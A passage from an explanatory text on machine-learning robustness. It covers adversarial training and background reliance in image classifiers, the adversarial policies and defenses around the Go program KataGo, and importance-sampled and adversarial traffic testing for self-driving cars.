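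This changes if the spurious feature has a larger scale. In the last row X₂ = 3X₁, so a weight of ⅓ on the spurious feature gives the same predictions, and a change of ε in that feature moves them by only ε/3. Adversarial training under an L-infinity attack then favors dropping the core feature entirely.

Relying on the spurious feature causes errors when the correlation breaks, as when a bird appears on the wrong background and the feature changes sign. The weights (1, 0) still predict X₁, but the weights (½, ½) predict zero for every bird, and (0, ⅓) predict −X₁, the opposite of the right answer.

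*Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (2023) shows that L2 adversarial training behaves much like ridge regression, an older statistical method for keeping weights small that tends to spread weight over correlated features. L-infinity training behaves like the lasso, another such method, which sets many weights to exactly zero.

Real spurious features rarely carry the same signal as core ones, so Moayeri and colleagues also solved the problem for two core and three spurious features that were only partly correlated. As the attack budget grew, L1 and L2 attacks shifted increasing weight onto the spurious features. L-infinity attacks did so only after the researchers scaled those features up. When the researchers randomly disturbed the correlations, performance consistently fell more for models that used all five features than for models restricted to the core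 ones.

The theorem assumes that core and spurious features are separate parts of the input, which fits a background better than a feature such as the bird's color. It also assumes unlimited training data. Under these assumptions, ordinary training ignores backgrounds, so adversarial training can only increase a model's reliance on them. But ordinary image networks already use backgrounds, and the theorem does not rule out that adversarial training reduces their reliance.

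### Twenty networks on five benchmarks

Moayeri and colleagues compared ordinary ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 networks with published versions that other researchers had trained adversarially on ImageNet. The adversarial training used five L2 budgets from 0.25 to 5 and five L-infinity budgets from 0.5/255 to 8/255.

| Benchmark | What it measures | After L2 training | After L-infinity training |
|---|---|---|---|
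| ObjectNet | Share of ImageNet accuracy kept on household objects in unusual positions and settings | Lower | Lower |
| RIVAL10 (10 classes) | Sensitivity to noise on the object, relative to noise on the background | Lower | Lower |
| Salient ImageNet-1M (1,000 classes) | The same, for core regions of the picture | Lower | No consistent fall |
| ImageNet-9 | Accuracy lost when backgrounds come from random classes | Greater loss in 9 of 10 networks | Greater loss in 5 of 10 |
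| Waterbirds | Accuracy lost when birds are on the unusual background | Greater loss in 10 of 10 | Greater loss in 6 of 10 |

ImageNet-9 best isolates the effect of the background. One version of the test places each object on a background from another picture of the same class, and a second version uses a background from a random class. Both versions involve cutting and pasting, so the difference in accuracy between them is due to the misleading background and not the editing. An ordinary ResNet-50 lost 9.7% of its accuracy between the two versions, and the one trained with the largest L2 budget lost 18.9%. That network was also much less accurate on ImageNet, at 56.1% compared with 75.8%. Dividing each loss by the network's own accuracy partly allows for this.

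For L-infinity training, five or six networks out of ten is about what we would expect if the training had no effect on reliance on backgrounds, although the losses tended to grow with the budget. General accuracy doesn't explain the difference between the norms, because the two sets of networks are about equally accurate at each step, down to 56.1% and 54.5% for a ResNet-50 with the largest budgets. Moayeri and colleagues suspect that scale matters here as it does in the linear model. Making one class's background look like another's takes a large change when there are ten very different classes, as in RIVAL10, but a small change is often enough when there are a thousand, so the background then offers less protection.

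The ObjectNet result is harder to interpret because its photographs also show objects from odd angles. Comparing the share of accuracy each network keeps is a weaker control than the line Taori and colleagues fitted, because less accurate models may keep a smaller share even without adversarial training. But the same networks kept a roughly constant share of their accuracy on ImageNet-C, where noise and blur affect both object and background. This supports the view that adversarial training is especially harmful when the usual background is missing. The ImageNet-C comparison covered noise, blur and digital corruptions but left out weather corruptions, including fog, where earlier studies had found large losses.

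The L2 result also held for five other network designs. Wider ResNets showed the same pattern overall, but in some cases L-infinity training seemed to reduce reliance on backgrounds. Moayeri and colleagues note that their theory doesn't explain this reduction. Reliance on backgrounds might have contributed to the losses of adversarially fine-tuned CLIP models on ImageNet-A, but none of these studies tested that.

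### A spurious feature that protects against attack

Moayeri and colleagues found that adding a spurious feature to training images can make a network more accurate under attack. Some researchers had argued that networks are easy to attack because they rely on such features, which implies that removing them should make a network safer. Moayeri and colleagues tinted CIFAR-10 images so that five of the classes were usually slightly red and the other five usually slightly green, then trained ordinary networks on them. The more reliably the tint matched the class, the more accurate the network was under attack, as long as the test images had the same tints. The gain under attack was up to four times the gain on unattacked images.

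The tint raised one color channel by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, about eight times the usual attack budget of 8/255. An attacker with that budget could weaken the tint but not erase it. Backgrounds had a similar effect in ImageNet-9. Under attack, networks trained and tested on pictures with matching backgrounds were more accurate than networks trained and tested on pictures with random backgrounds. In nearly all cases, this advantage was larger than it was without an attack.

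A model can therefore resist pixel attacks better because it relies on an irrelevant feature, such as the background. A developer who measures only accuracy under attack, on test pictures with the usual backgrounds, would count this as progress. The spurious features that make networks vulnerable to attack may also be different from backgrounds, such as faint patterns that a small change to the pixels can erase.

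### When L-infinity perturbations help

Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, looked for the conditions under which the trade-off disappears. Their model is a classifier with two features: a core feature that always agrees with the label, and a spurious feature that agrees with it in a fraction ζ of the training data. Waterbirds corresponds to ζ = 0.95, and ζ = 0.5 means no bias. Each feature also has a separability, m = μᵀΣ⁻¹μ, where μ and −μ are the centers of the two classes' clusters and Σ describes their spread. Separability is large when the clusters are far apart relative to their spread.

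Real adversarial training is hard to analyze because the attack changes whenever the model does. Wang, Pan and Wang therefore split it into two stages. They trained a classifier on clean data, shifted every training example against that classifier, and trained a second classifier on the shifted data. They compared the two classifiers on clean test data in which the spurious feature was uninformative.

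L2 perturbations mostly lowered accuracy on this balanced test. L-infinity perturbations raised it when the bias was moderate, over a wide range of separabilities, and when the bias was severe but the core feature was easier to separate than the spurious one. When the bias was severe and the spurious feature was easier to separate, both types of perturbation lowered accuracy.

A rough calculation helps explain the pattern. Suppose each feature is a single number with a standard deviation of 1. The core feature's average signal is μ₁. The spurious feature points the right way in a fraction ζ of cases and the wrong way in the rest, so its average signal is (2ζ − 1)μ₂. An L-infinity attack subtracts the same amount, ε, from both signals, and so takes a larger share of the weaker one. With ε = 0.1:

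| Situation | ζ | Core signal | Spurious signal | Share of core signal lost | Share of spurious signal lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate bias, equal separability | 0.7 | 1 | 0.4 | 10% | 25% |
| Severe bias, core easier to separate | 0.95 | 3 | 0.9 | 3% | 11% |
| Severe bias, spurious easier to separate | 0.95 | 1 | 2.7 | 10% | 4% |

In the top two rows, the attack mainly damages the spurious feature, and the second classifier learns to rely on it less. In the bottom row, the attack damages the core feature more. An L2 attack puts most of its change into whichever feature has the most weight, so it doesn't target the weaker feature in this way.

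This could account for the mixed results of L-infinity training on real networks, including the cases where it reduced reliance on backgrounds. But Wang, Pan and Wang tested their theory only with linear classifiers on synthetic Gaussian data with two features. Standard adversarial training, with a new attack at every step, gave the same pattern on this data. Their theoretical comparison used a budget of 0.01, a hundredth of each feature's standard deviation, so it is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size. They also point out that separability is hard to measure in real photographs. Developers therefore can't yet use the theory to predict whether L-infinity training will help with a particular dataset.

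### Photographs that only the adversarially trained network gets right

Adversarial training lowers accuracy on ordinary photographs overall, but it also corrects some mistakes. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Jammers*, sorted the 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs by whether an ordinary ResNet-50 and one trained with an L2 budget of 1 classified them correctly:

| Correct network | Photographs | Share |
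|---|---|---|
| Both | 33,071 | 66.1% |
| Only the ordinary one | 5,002 | 10.0% |
| Only the adversarially trained one | 2,140 | 4.3% |
| Neither | 9,787 | 19.6% |

Zhang and colleagues call the 2,140 photographs "jammed". In their account, fine detail that people hardly notice misleads the ordinary network, and the adversarially trained one succeeds because it is less sensitive to such detail. For three ResNet designs and both norms at this training strength, 4.3% to 5.0% of the photographs were jammed, while only the ordinary network was right on 8.3% to 12.3%. The trade-off worsened with larger budgets. At an L2 budget of 3, only the adversarially trained ResNet-50 was right on 1,807 photographs, and only the ordinary one was right on 8,463.

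To test the explanation, Zhang and colleagues removed fine detail from the photographs with a low-pass filter. The ordinary network then classified 31.8% of the jammed photographs correctly, up from none. Its accuracy fell to 85.1% on the photographs both networks had classified correctly. A stronger filter cut its accuracy from 100% to 23.7% on those that only it had classified correctly.

The opposite directions of these changes are weak evidence by themselves, because the researchers defined the groups so that the ordinary network's accuracy was 0% on one and 100% on the other. Any change to the pictures could only raise the first figure and lower the second. The 31.8% is more interesting, since blurring usually makes recognition harder. But many of the jammed photographs may have been close calls, where almost any small change could have corrected the answer. The ordinary network's average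 confidence in its wrong answers on them was 52%, compared with 66% for its answers on the photographs that only it got right.

Cropping had a similar effect. Zhang and colleagues trimmed 2% from the edges of every photograph, enlarged the rest to the original size and ran both networks again. Of the 2,140 jammed photographs, 738 were no longer jammed, but 873 others became jammed. Cropping is therefore not a general defense, because it introduces about as many errors as it removes. The researchers see this as evidence that jamming depends on a precise alignment between fine detail and the layout of the picture, but a large pool of borderline photographs would also produce this turnover.

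In another test, they moved the fine detail of jammed photographs onto photographs that both networks had classified correctly. The ordinary network gave the jammed photograph's wrong answer in only 0.17% of cases. The misleading detail therefore isn't a trigger that an attacker could copy from one picture to another, though the target photographs were all easy for both networks.

Two networks can disagree this often even when they are trained the same way. *No One Representation to Rule Them All* (Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk, 2021) compared two ordinary ResNet-50s that differed only in their random starting weights. On 8.5% of ImageNet photographs, exactly one of the two was right. Since they were almost equally accurate overall, each was right alone on about 4%, nearly the same share as the jammed photographs. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (Bhojanapalli, Wilber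 and colleagues, 2021) found that a retrained ordinary ResNet-50 changed its answer on 5.9% of the photographs that an earlier run had got right, or about 4.5% of all photographs.

Such disagreements come from a limited pool of images. In *Trivial or impossible* (2021), 13 variants of ResNet-18 all correctly classified the same 48.2% of ImageNet photographs and all misclassified another 14.3%, so they differed only on the remaining 37.5%. Which photographs are jammed also depends heavily on the networks. When Zhang and colleagues changed only the budget of the adversarially trained network, 40% to 47% of the photographs jammed under either budget were jammed under both. Between different network designs, the overlap was typically below 15%.

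Disagreement alone can therefore show that two networks make different mistakes, but not that fine detail caused those mistakes or that adversarial training corrected them. The share of photographs that only the ordinary network got right, 10.0%, is more than twice the share that retraining produces, and it reflects the loss of accuracy from adversarial training. A better test of the jamming account would apply the same filter to photographs that one ordinary network gets wrong and a retrained copy gets right. If the filter also corrected about a third of those errors, its effect would not depend on adversarial training.

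## Superhuman Go programs beaten by weak opponents

Image classifiers still make mistakes that people don't, so their weakness under attack might only mean that they aren't good enough yet. The board game Go can test this explanation, because the best Go programs play far better than any human. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack on KataGo, the strongest program with public code. The opponent trained for the attack won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, but it lost to human amateurs.

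### How KataGo learns and searches

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19 × 19 grid, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Connected stones of one color form a group, and the empty points next to it are its liberties. A player captures an opponent's group by filling its last liberty. A group that encloses two separate empty spaces, called eyes, is safe because the opponent can't fill both at once.

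KataGo's creator, David Wu, built on the methods of AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. AlphaGo combined learned pattern recognition with a limited search (Dean, 2026, *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later*). A neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning. Tree search tries the promising moves and likely replies, using the network to evaluate the resulting positions. The number of "visits" is roughly the number of positions the search examines before each move. In self-play, KataGo uses search to choose moves for both sides, and the network learns to predict the winner and the moves the search favored. The improved network makes the next round of search stronger.

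With 4,096 visits per move, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. At ten million visits, each move takes more than an hour, even on high-end home hardware.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, give several reasons why Go looked favorable for robustness. The programs' ordinary play is far above human level. An attacker can make only one legal move per turn, whereas an attacker on an image model can alter thousands of pixels at once. Robustness also need not reduce ordinary strength, since a perfect player would be impossible to exploit.

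KataGo's opponent in self-play always shares its tendencies and weaknesses, so self-play differs from adversarial training even though both players try to win. The naturally rare inputs in Go are the positions that self-play games seldom reach, so the network gets little training on them.

### An opponent trained against one program

Wang and colleagues assumed that an attacker could run KataGo's network on any position but couldn't see its parameters. They trained their attacker by victim-play, meaning it played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. Learning from both sides' moves would have taught it to imitate KataGo instead of exploiting it. When the attacker searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The attacker started with random play, so the researchers first matched it against early, weak versions of KataGo, then used stronger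 versions and more search as its win rate rose.

The first attacker won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. Training the attacker took 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. After the researchers added a fixed rule about when KataGo may pass, this attacker lost all 1,000 test games.

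They repeated the training against the patched program and got a different attack, the cyclic attack, in which KataGo loses a large ring-shaped group. It also worked against KataGo without the patch. The new attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo had 4,096 visits per move, 82% of 50 games at a million visits, and 72% of 50 games at ten million, with a margin of error of about 12 points on the last figure. The attacker needed only 600 visits per move. Its training took 2,223 GPU-days (one GPU-day is one graphics processor running for a day), or about 14% of KataGo's training computation. Tseng and colleagues later used a higher estimate of KataGo's training computation, which lowers the share to 10%.

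The attacker loses to amateurs even though it beats KataGo, which beats professionals, so it can't be winning through general skill. For most of a game it loses to the attacker, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and it often detects the danger only one move before the capture.

Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned the attack from the game records and won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without help from a computer. He also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone. Other players have since used the attack against several other programs. The trained attacker transferred less well. Without retraining, it won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, partly because its search still simulated KataGo's replies.

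### Why a ring misleads the network

In a typical game, the attacker builds a small group and lets KataGo surround it. KataGo's surrounding stones form a ring, which the attacker then encloses and captures. An amateur would avoid this by capturing the small group first.

In a forum post that luigi quotes in *Ars Technica article about go*, Wu says he thinks the network has learned to do something like follow a group in every direction, adding up eyes and liberties until it reaches each end. A ring has no end, so the network would count the same eyes or liberties repeatedly. If it counted one eye twice, for example, a group in danger would look safe.

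Overcounting eyes should be especially misleading. A comment on *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* points out that groups with two or more eyes almost always survive in the training data, whatever surrounds them. A network that counts two eyes where there is only one will therefore rate the group as almost certainly safe. Having many liberties is a less reliable sign of safety, so overcounting them won't necessarily produce the same confidence.

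A reader of *Go has been un-solved* doubted that counting fully explained the failures, because KataGo solves simpler problems involving liberties inside a group. Wu replied that this supports his account, since the failures consistently appear when there is a large ring. Measurements inside the network also suggest that the ring matters. When Wang and colleagues broke a ring by changing one stone, the largest differences in one of the network's later layers appeared in a few channels, and training against the attack changed those channels in a similar way. These results don't show that the network counts in the way Wu describes.

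Wu estimates that the faulty method gives the right answer on more than 99.9% of the data from natural games. Even when it miscounts, the group often survives. Self-play therefore did little to teach the network a better method, and professional games contain too few large rings to supply the missing examples.

The weakness was partly known before the attack. A few years earlier, people had noticed that programs of this type often misjudged "two-headed dragons", ring-shaped groups whose eyes look false but keep the group alive. But as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited such a weakness to beat KataGo, although many enthusiasts and professionals had used the program since 2019. The adversarial search found a way to use this rare misjudgment to win almost every game.

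### Measuring robustness by its cost

A perturbation budget makes little sense in Go, where an attacker may play any legal move. Tseng and colleagues propose three other standards. A program is human-robust if it never loses through a mistake that a person of ordinary skill would reliably avoid. Its training-compute robustness is the cost of training an opponent that beats it. For a program π, this is

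R_p(π) = the least computation that trains an opponent to beat π in at least a share 1 − p of games,

where the opponent may use no more computation per move than π. A successful attack puts an upper limit on R_p(π). A failed attack doesn't put a lower limit on it, because a cheaper attack may exist. Dividing by the computation that went into π gives a relative figure, which can't exceed 1 at p = ½, since repeating π's own training would produce an equal opponent that wins half the games.

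The remaining standard, inference-compute robustness, is how quickly a program's results against an attacker improve as it searches more. A natural comparison is how quickly its results improve against a copy of itself whose search stays fixed.

### Three defenses

In December 2022, Wu began starting 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from hand-made positions in which the cyclic attack was already under way. He later added positions that online players had found, and the share rose to a few tenths of a percent. The defense worked against the original attacker. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the researchers' website, the May 2023 version of KataGo, playing without search, won 94.1% of 2,000 games against it.

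Tseng and colleagues report that retraining the attacker brought its win rate against the defended program from 0% back up to 92%. They also found a new "gift" attack, which involves no ring. KataGo gives away two stones as if it could capture one in return, but a rule against repeating an earlier position forbids the recapture.

Wu then added positions from the gift attack and from a retrained cyclic attack to KataGo's training. By May 2024, the gift attack's win rate at 512 visits had dropped from 91% to 0%, and the cyclic attack's win rate at 4,096 visits had dropped from 65% to 3%. Tseng and colleagues trained an older cyclic attacker for another 293 GPU-days, and it beat the May 2024 version in 75% of games at 4,096 visits. This extra training used less than 1% of the computation that went into that version of KataGo, or 9% counting the attacker's earlier training.

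The second defense, iterated adversarial training, was meant to prepare KataGo for attackers that retrain. Over nine rounds, Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo against the latest attacker, then trained the attacker against the improved KataGo. About 18% of KataGo's training games were against the attacker and the rest were self-play. With moderate search, each new version of KataGo soon won more than 95% of its games against the attacker it had trained on, and it usually beat all the earlier attackers too.

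To test the final defender, the researchers trained a new attacker without exposing it to any of the intermediate versions. Training started from an early checkpoint, from before the original attacker had learned the cyclic attack, but the new attacker still learned a cyclic attack. It won 81% of games at 512 visits after training with less than 5% of the computation used to train the defender. However, most of the defender's total came from KataGo's ordinary training. The nine rounds of defense training added about 6,600 GPU-days, and the new attacker used 1,401, about a fifth as many.

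Nine rounds also seem to have made KataGo somewhat weaker in ordinary games. The original network won 66% of its games against the final defender when both had 4,096 visits.

The third defense replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer. The convolutional network processes the board mostly in small neighborhoods, and Wu had suggested that it might learn a local way of judging groups that fails on large ones. A vision transformer can relate distant parts of the board directly. Tseng and colleagues trained one entirely by self-play, and they describe it on their website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, as just short of superhuman at 32,768 visits.

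The original cyclic attacker won 2.5% of games against the transformer at 512 visits. A retrained version won 78% at 65,536 visits. The retraining took about 410 GPU-days, compared with 563 to train the transformer, so this result is weak evidence of how much compute an attacker would need to beat a better-trained transformer. But it does show that the weakness is not limited to convolutional networks.

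| Defender | Attacker | Attacker's share of defender's training computation | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defense | Original cyclic | 10% | 97% at 4,096 visits, 72% at ten million |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 6% | 91% at 512 |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained cyclic | 13% | 65% at 4,096, 27% at 65,536 |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Retrained cyclic | 9% | 75% at 4,096, 56% at 65,536 |
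| KataGo after nine rounds | Last attacker in the series | 26% | 59% at 4,096, 42% at 65,536 |
| KataGo after nine rounds | New cyclic attacker | 5% | 81% at 512, 4% at 4,096 |
| Vision transformer | Retrained cyclic | 467% | 78% at 65,536 |

### What the defenses and search improved

The defenses made attacks harder, especially against programs that search deeply. The original attacker quickly learned to beat the undefended KataGo at high visit counts. The new attacker, trained against the nine-round defender, stopped improving, and its win rate fell from 81% when the defender used 512 visits to 4% when it used 4,096.

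Deep search was not enough to stop the last attacker in the series, which had trained for longer and won 42% of games against a defender using 65,536 visits. The undefended program did much worse, losing 82% of games at a million visits, but it faced a different attacker, so the comparison is only rough. Against the strongest attackers, every defended program also needed a larger increase in search than it would have needed to beat a copy of itself whose search stayed fixed.

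A likely reason is that the search relies on the same network that misjudges the ring. The search can find the capture if it follows the moves far enough, but it tends to explore a position less when the network rates it as safe. Developers have tried a similar defense for language models, giving them extra reasoning time.

None of the programs was human-robust. Amateurs can defend against all these attacks almost every time, because they only need to capture the inner group or refuse to make the gift.

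### Why more examples did not cover the rest

Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any one fixed attacker is easy, and that the difficulty is the variety of rings, which differ in size, position, the shape of the group inside, and the stones around them. These differences hardly matter to a person, but a network that had learned to handle one version often failed on another.

Wu makes a similar point in the Go Magic interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*. Capturing races vary in the number of liberties, the size of the eyes, and how many groups are fighting at once, and a ring can occur with any combination of these. If ten such features each had only three possible values, there would be 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations. Wu says that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the cyclic positions it used to get wrong, but that some specific configurations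 still defeat it.

In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, Wu argues against putting much weight on which variant of the ring an attacker uses, because a defender has to handle every variant and an attacker needs only one that works. The defenses may still have left attackers fewer options. One attacker trained against the December 2023 version built nearly the same inner shape every time, and Tseng and colleagues suspect that few other weaknesses remained.

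Developers have fixed other weaknesses more successfully. Wang mentions the ladder, a chase that can run across the whole board, and Mi Yuting's Flying Dagger, a complicated opening sequence. Many programs once mishandled both, but developers added targeted countermeasures, and players can no longer use either to consistently beat top programs such as KataGo. The fixes may have held because these problems are narrower than the full variety of rings.

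Wu's work on a famous Japanese problem from the early 1700s also shows how well training can work on a narrow target. It features a huge group that is one move from capture but that the opponent can't safely take. Such positions are so rare in normal play that an ordinary Go network is almost useless on them. About halfway through a week of training on this one position, KataGo began to find good moves that Wu had not seen in earlier analyses. The composer meant the position to be hard for people, not neural networks, so it is a naturally rare input for KataGo.

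Covering more rings would require many more attacks. In the nine-round experiment, finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as defending against them. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes a faster method, MADRID, which looks for varied situations in which an agent fails and doesn't require training an attacker. But a situation in which KataGo fails is only part of an attack, since the attacker also has to steer a game toward it. Tseng and colleagues suggest other remedies, such as training against a varied population of opponents or updating the program while someone is trying to exploit it.

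### How far Go stands in for natural shift

In Go, the rules stay the same and the network always receives the exact position, so the data can shift only through the players' moves, not through anything like fog or a new camera. The closest thing to a natural distribution shift is an opponent with an unusual style who isn't trying to confuse the program.

Neither study measured how often KataGo misjudges rings that arise by chance in games with such opponents. The hand-made training positions were not natural either, because they came from the attack and from people looking for more examples. KataGo's case is therefore weak evidence about whether training on naturally rare positions would have stopped an attacker.

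The Go case is better evidence on transfer in the other direction, from adversarial training to naturally rare inputs. If Wu is right that KataGo now judges most cyclic positions correctly, then training on the results of adversarial search has also helped it handle rings that occur by accident. Go also clearly shows that greater ordinary ability did not guarantee robustness to adversarial search. KataGo improved enormously through self-play but kept a weakness that an opponent could find with about a tenth of the compute used to train it.

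### KataGo since 2024

In July 2026, the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo by two games to one, as 강 (2026) reports in *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*. Shin started each game with a two-stone advantage, worth about 17 points according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), a Chinese newspaper report on the second game. KataGo had 20 seconds per move and couldn't compute during Shin's turns. In the second game, Shin chose the Flying Dagger opening to fill much of the board early and leave KataGo less room to catch up, then protected his lead. Shin won by ordinary means with a two-stone head start, while Pelrine had used the cyclic attack to beat a KataGo bot after giving it nine stones.

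A month later, the former champion Ke Jie said on a livestream that people can beat the best Go programs by playing as if they didn't understand the game, even after giving the program nine stones. 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026) quotes the remark without naming a version of any current program, so the remark doesn't show whether the latest KataGo still has the weakness.

KataGo's networks have also changed. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) introduced ResTNet, which combines convolutional and transformer layers. On positions from 24 games that Wang and colleagues had published, ResTNet reduced the estimated probability of a successful cyclic attack from 70% to 24%. It was also stronger in ordinary play. But the 24 games were already recorded, so nobody had searched for positions that would fool ResTNet itself.

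In summer 2026, KataGo's developers released their own transformer networks. *Transformers are here*, an announcement by AI Sensei, which sells Go analysis, describes them as significantly stronger, with fewer misreadings in complicated fights. No one seems to have published an attempt to train an attacker against them. Tseng and colleagues found the same weakness in their transformer as in KataGo, but theirs was small and briefly trained, and they don't rule out that a much deeper one would avoid it.

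## Self-driving cars: rare traffic and hostile inputs

Self-driving cars often encounter strange scenes by chance, and people may also create such scenes deliberately. A Go program, by contrast, seldom encounters a strange position unless an opponent steers toward it. Engineers use adversarial search to find crashes that might otherwise appear only after millions of miles of driving, and more recently to train driving systems. In simulation, this training usually reduces crashes in ordinary recorded traffic too. There is much less evidence on whether experience with rare traffic protects a car from someone who tampers with its signs or sensors.

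### How many miles without a death

Suppose human drivers cause r deaths per mile and a driverless fleet has the same rate. If deaths are independent events, the chance that the fleet drives n miles without one is

(1 − r)^n ≈ e^(−rn).

To show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher than the human rate of r per mile, a fleet must drive far enough without a death that a fleet with the human rate would have at most a 5% chance of doing the same. That distance is n = −ln(0.05)/r miles, or about 3/r. Kalra and Paddock (2016) did this calculation for US roads in *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report. At the rate they used, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the fleet needs to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

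The US death rate has barely changed since. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025*, a release from the federal road-safety regulator, estimates 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles for 2025, which makes the requirement 272 million miles. NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) projects a rate of 0.99 for the first quarter of 2026, which would raise the requirement to 303 million miles, because the test gets longer as human drivers get safer.

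A fleet with half the human death rate would still probably fail this test, since it has only a 22% chance of driving 272 million miles without a death. If one death occurs, the total needed rises to about 431 million miles. Measuring a death rate to within 20% takes about 96 deaths, or 8.7 billion miles at the human rate. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone can't provide enough evidence of safety. The calculation also assumes that the cars stay the same throughout, but developers update their software every few weeks or months, and each update changes the error set.

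### Recovering the natural crash rate from staged crashes

Simulation is cheaper than driving, but simulating ordinary traffic wastes nearly all the computation on uneventful trips. Importance sampling makes dangerous events more common in the simulation and then corrects for having done so. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, applied it to whole drives among many other cars:

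1. Build a model of traffic from recorded driving. For any situation, it gives the probability of each maneuver another car might make next, such as braking or changing lanes.
2. Run the car under test in this traffic. At each moment, estimate how likely a crash is within the next second or so. While the danger is negligible, let every other car behave naturally.
3. When it isn't, select the car that poses the greatest danger. A neural network sets the probability that this car makes a specific harmful maneuver. The rest of the time it behaves naturally.
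4. Divide the natural probability of whatever the car did by its probability in the test. Multiply these ratios over the whole run to get the run's weight, W.
5. Add up the weights of the runs that ended in a crash and divide by the total number of runs.

If P(x) is the natural probability of a run x and q(x) is its probability in the test, then W(x) = P(x)/q(x) and

natural crash rate ≈ (1/n) × the sum of W(x) over the crashes in n runs.

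Suppose another driver cuts in sharply once in 10,000 trips, and the car under test crashes in 40% of those cases. Its natural crash rate from cut-ins is 0.00004. If the simulation produces a cut-in on half of all trips, 1,000 runs will include about 500 cut-ins and 200 crashes. Each crash has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002, so the weights add up to 0.04, and dividing by 1,000 gives the natural rate of 0.00004.

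In Feng and colleagues' basic experiment, a simulated car drove 400 meters on a two-lane highway. It crashed in 0.32% of the staged runs but in about one in six million natural ones. After reweighting, the two kinds of test agreed within their margins of error on the overall crash rate and the different types of crash.

Estimating the crash rate to within 30% took 190 million natural runs or 91,000 staged runs. The natural runs would contain about 30 crashes, and the staged runs about 290. The staged test needs more crashes because their weights differ, so a few of them can dominate the sum. But crashes were about 20,000 times as frequent in the staged runs, so the staged test needed only about 1/2,100 as many runs.

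Training the network was the hard part because most moments contain no danger, and an ordinary learning method gets almost no information from them. Feng and colleagues deleted those moments from the training data, which removed 99.8% of the steps in the basic experiment. They also penalized the network for each crash in proportion to its weight. Crashes that the test produces too rarely compared with natural traffic have larger weights, so the network learned to produce more of them.

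When the network learned from runs it had generated itself, the crash rate in the test rose steadily, but the estimate of the natural crash rate came out too low. A search can get very good at producing some crashes while missing others that matter more in ordinary traffic.

The researchers also tested a real car, a Lincoln running open-source driving software, on two closed tracks with simulated traffic around it. They needed 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other to get estimates as precise as those from more than 20 million tests per track with natural traffic would have been.

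If the traffic model gives an event a probability of zero, reweighting can't correct for it, and the estimate leaves it out however many runs there are. Feng and colleagues modeled moving vehicles and the shape of the road, but not weather or signs. Their estimate would not have included an overturned truck across the fast lane, like the one in Taiwan.

### The likeliest crash and the worst one

Researchers also search for individual crashes, to find out what to fix. A program that looks only for the most damaging scenario tends to find absurd ones. In this invented example, the more dangerous event is almost irrelevant to ordinary safety:

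| Event | Natural chance per trip | Chance of a crash if it happens | Crashes per billion trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another driver cuts in sharply | 1 in 10,000 | 2% | 2,000 |
| Another driver swerves across the median at the car | 1 in a billion | 100% | 1 |

A worst-case search returns the swerve, which no software could have avoided. Adaptive stress testing instead looks for the most probable path to a failure. It rewards a search program for causing a crash and subtracts a penalty for each unlikely event along the way, in effect solving

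max over x in E of P(x),

where E is the set of runs that end in failure. This would return the cut-in.

Importance sampling can also use likely failures to choose where to sample. *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* (2022) describes a method that finds the most likely scenario in each separate dangerous region and samples around all of them, so that it doesn't miss other types of crash when one type is common.

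All these methods rely on the natural probability P(x), which describes drivers who aren't trying to cause a crash. The reweighted crash rate therefore doesn't measure the risk from somebody who deliberately swerves at driverless cars.

### Training on adversarial traffic

Several groups have used adversarial search to find traffic scenarios for training driving systems, as well as for testing them. *CAT* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023), short for closed-loop adversarial training, used 500 nine-second scenes that Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company, had recorded on real roads. The system being trained controls one car in a simulator, and a second car becomes its opponent.

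For each scene, a program that predicts traffic proposes 32 paths the opponent might take. CAT then scores each path y against the learner's last five drives through the same scene:

score(y) = P(y) × the sum over recent drives z of P(z) × C(y, z).

P(y) is the prediction program's estimate of how likely the path is, and P(z) is its estimate for the learner's own drive. C is zero if the two cars don't collide and otherwise close to 1, with a small reduction for later collisions. The opponent takes the path with the highest score, the learner practices against it, and the process repeats. Like the searches over snow and noise in image recognition, this search is limited to changes that could plausibly occur.

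Zhang and colleagues trained on 400 scenes and tested on the other 100, first as recorded and then with an opponent that CAT had aimed at the finished driver:

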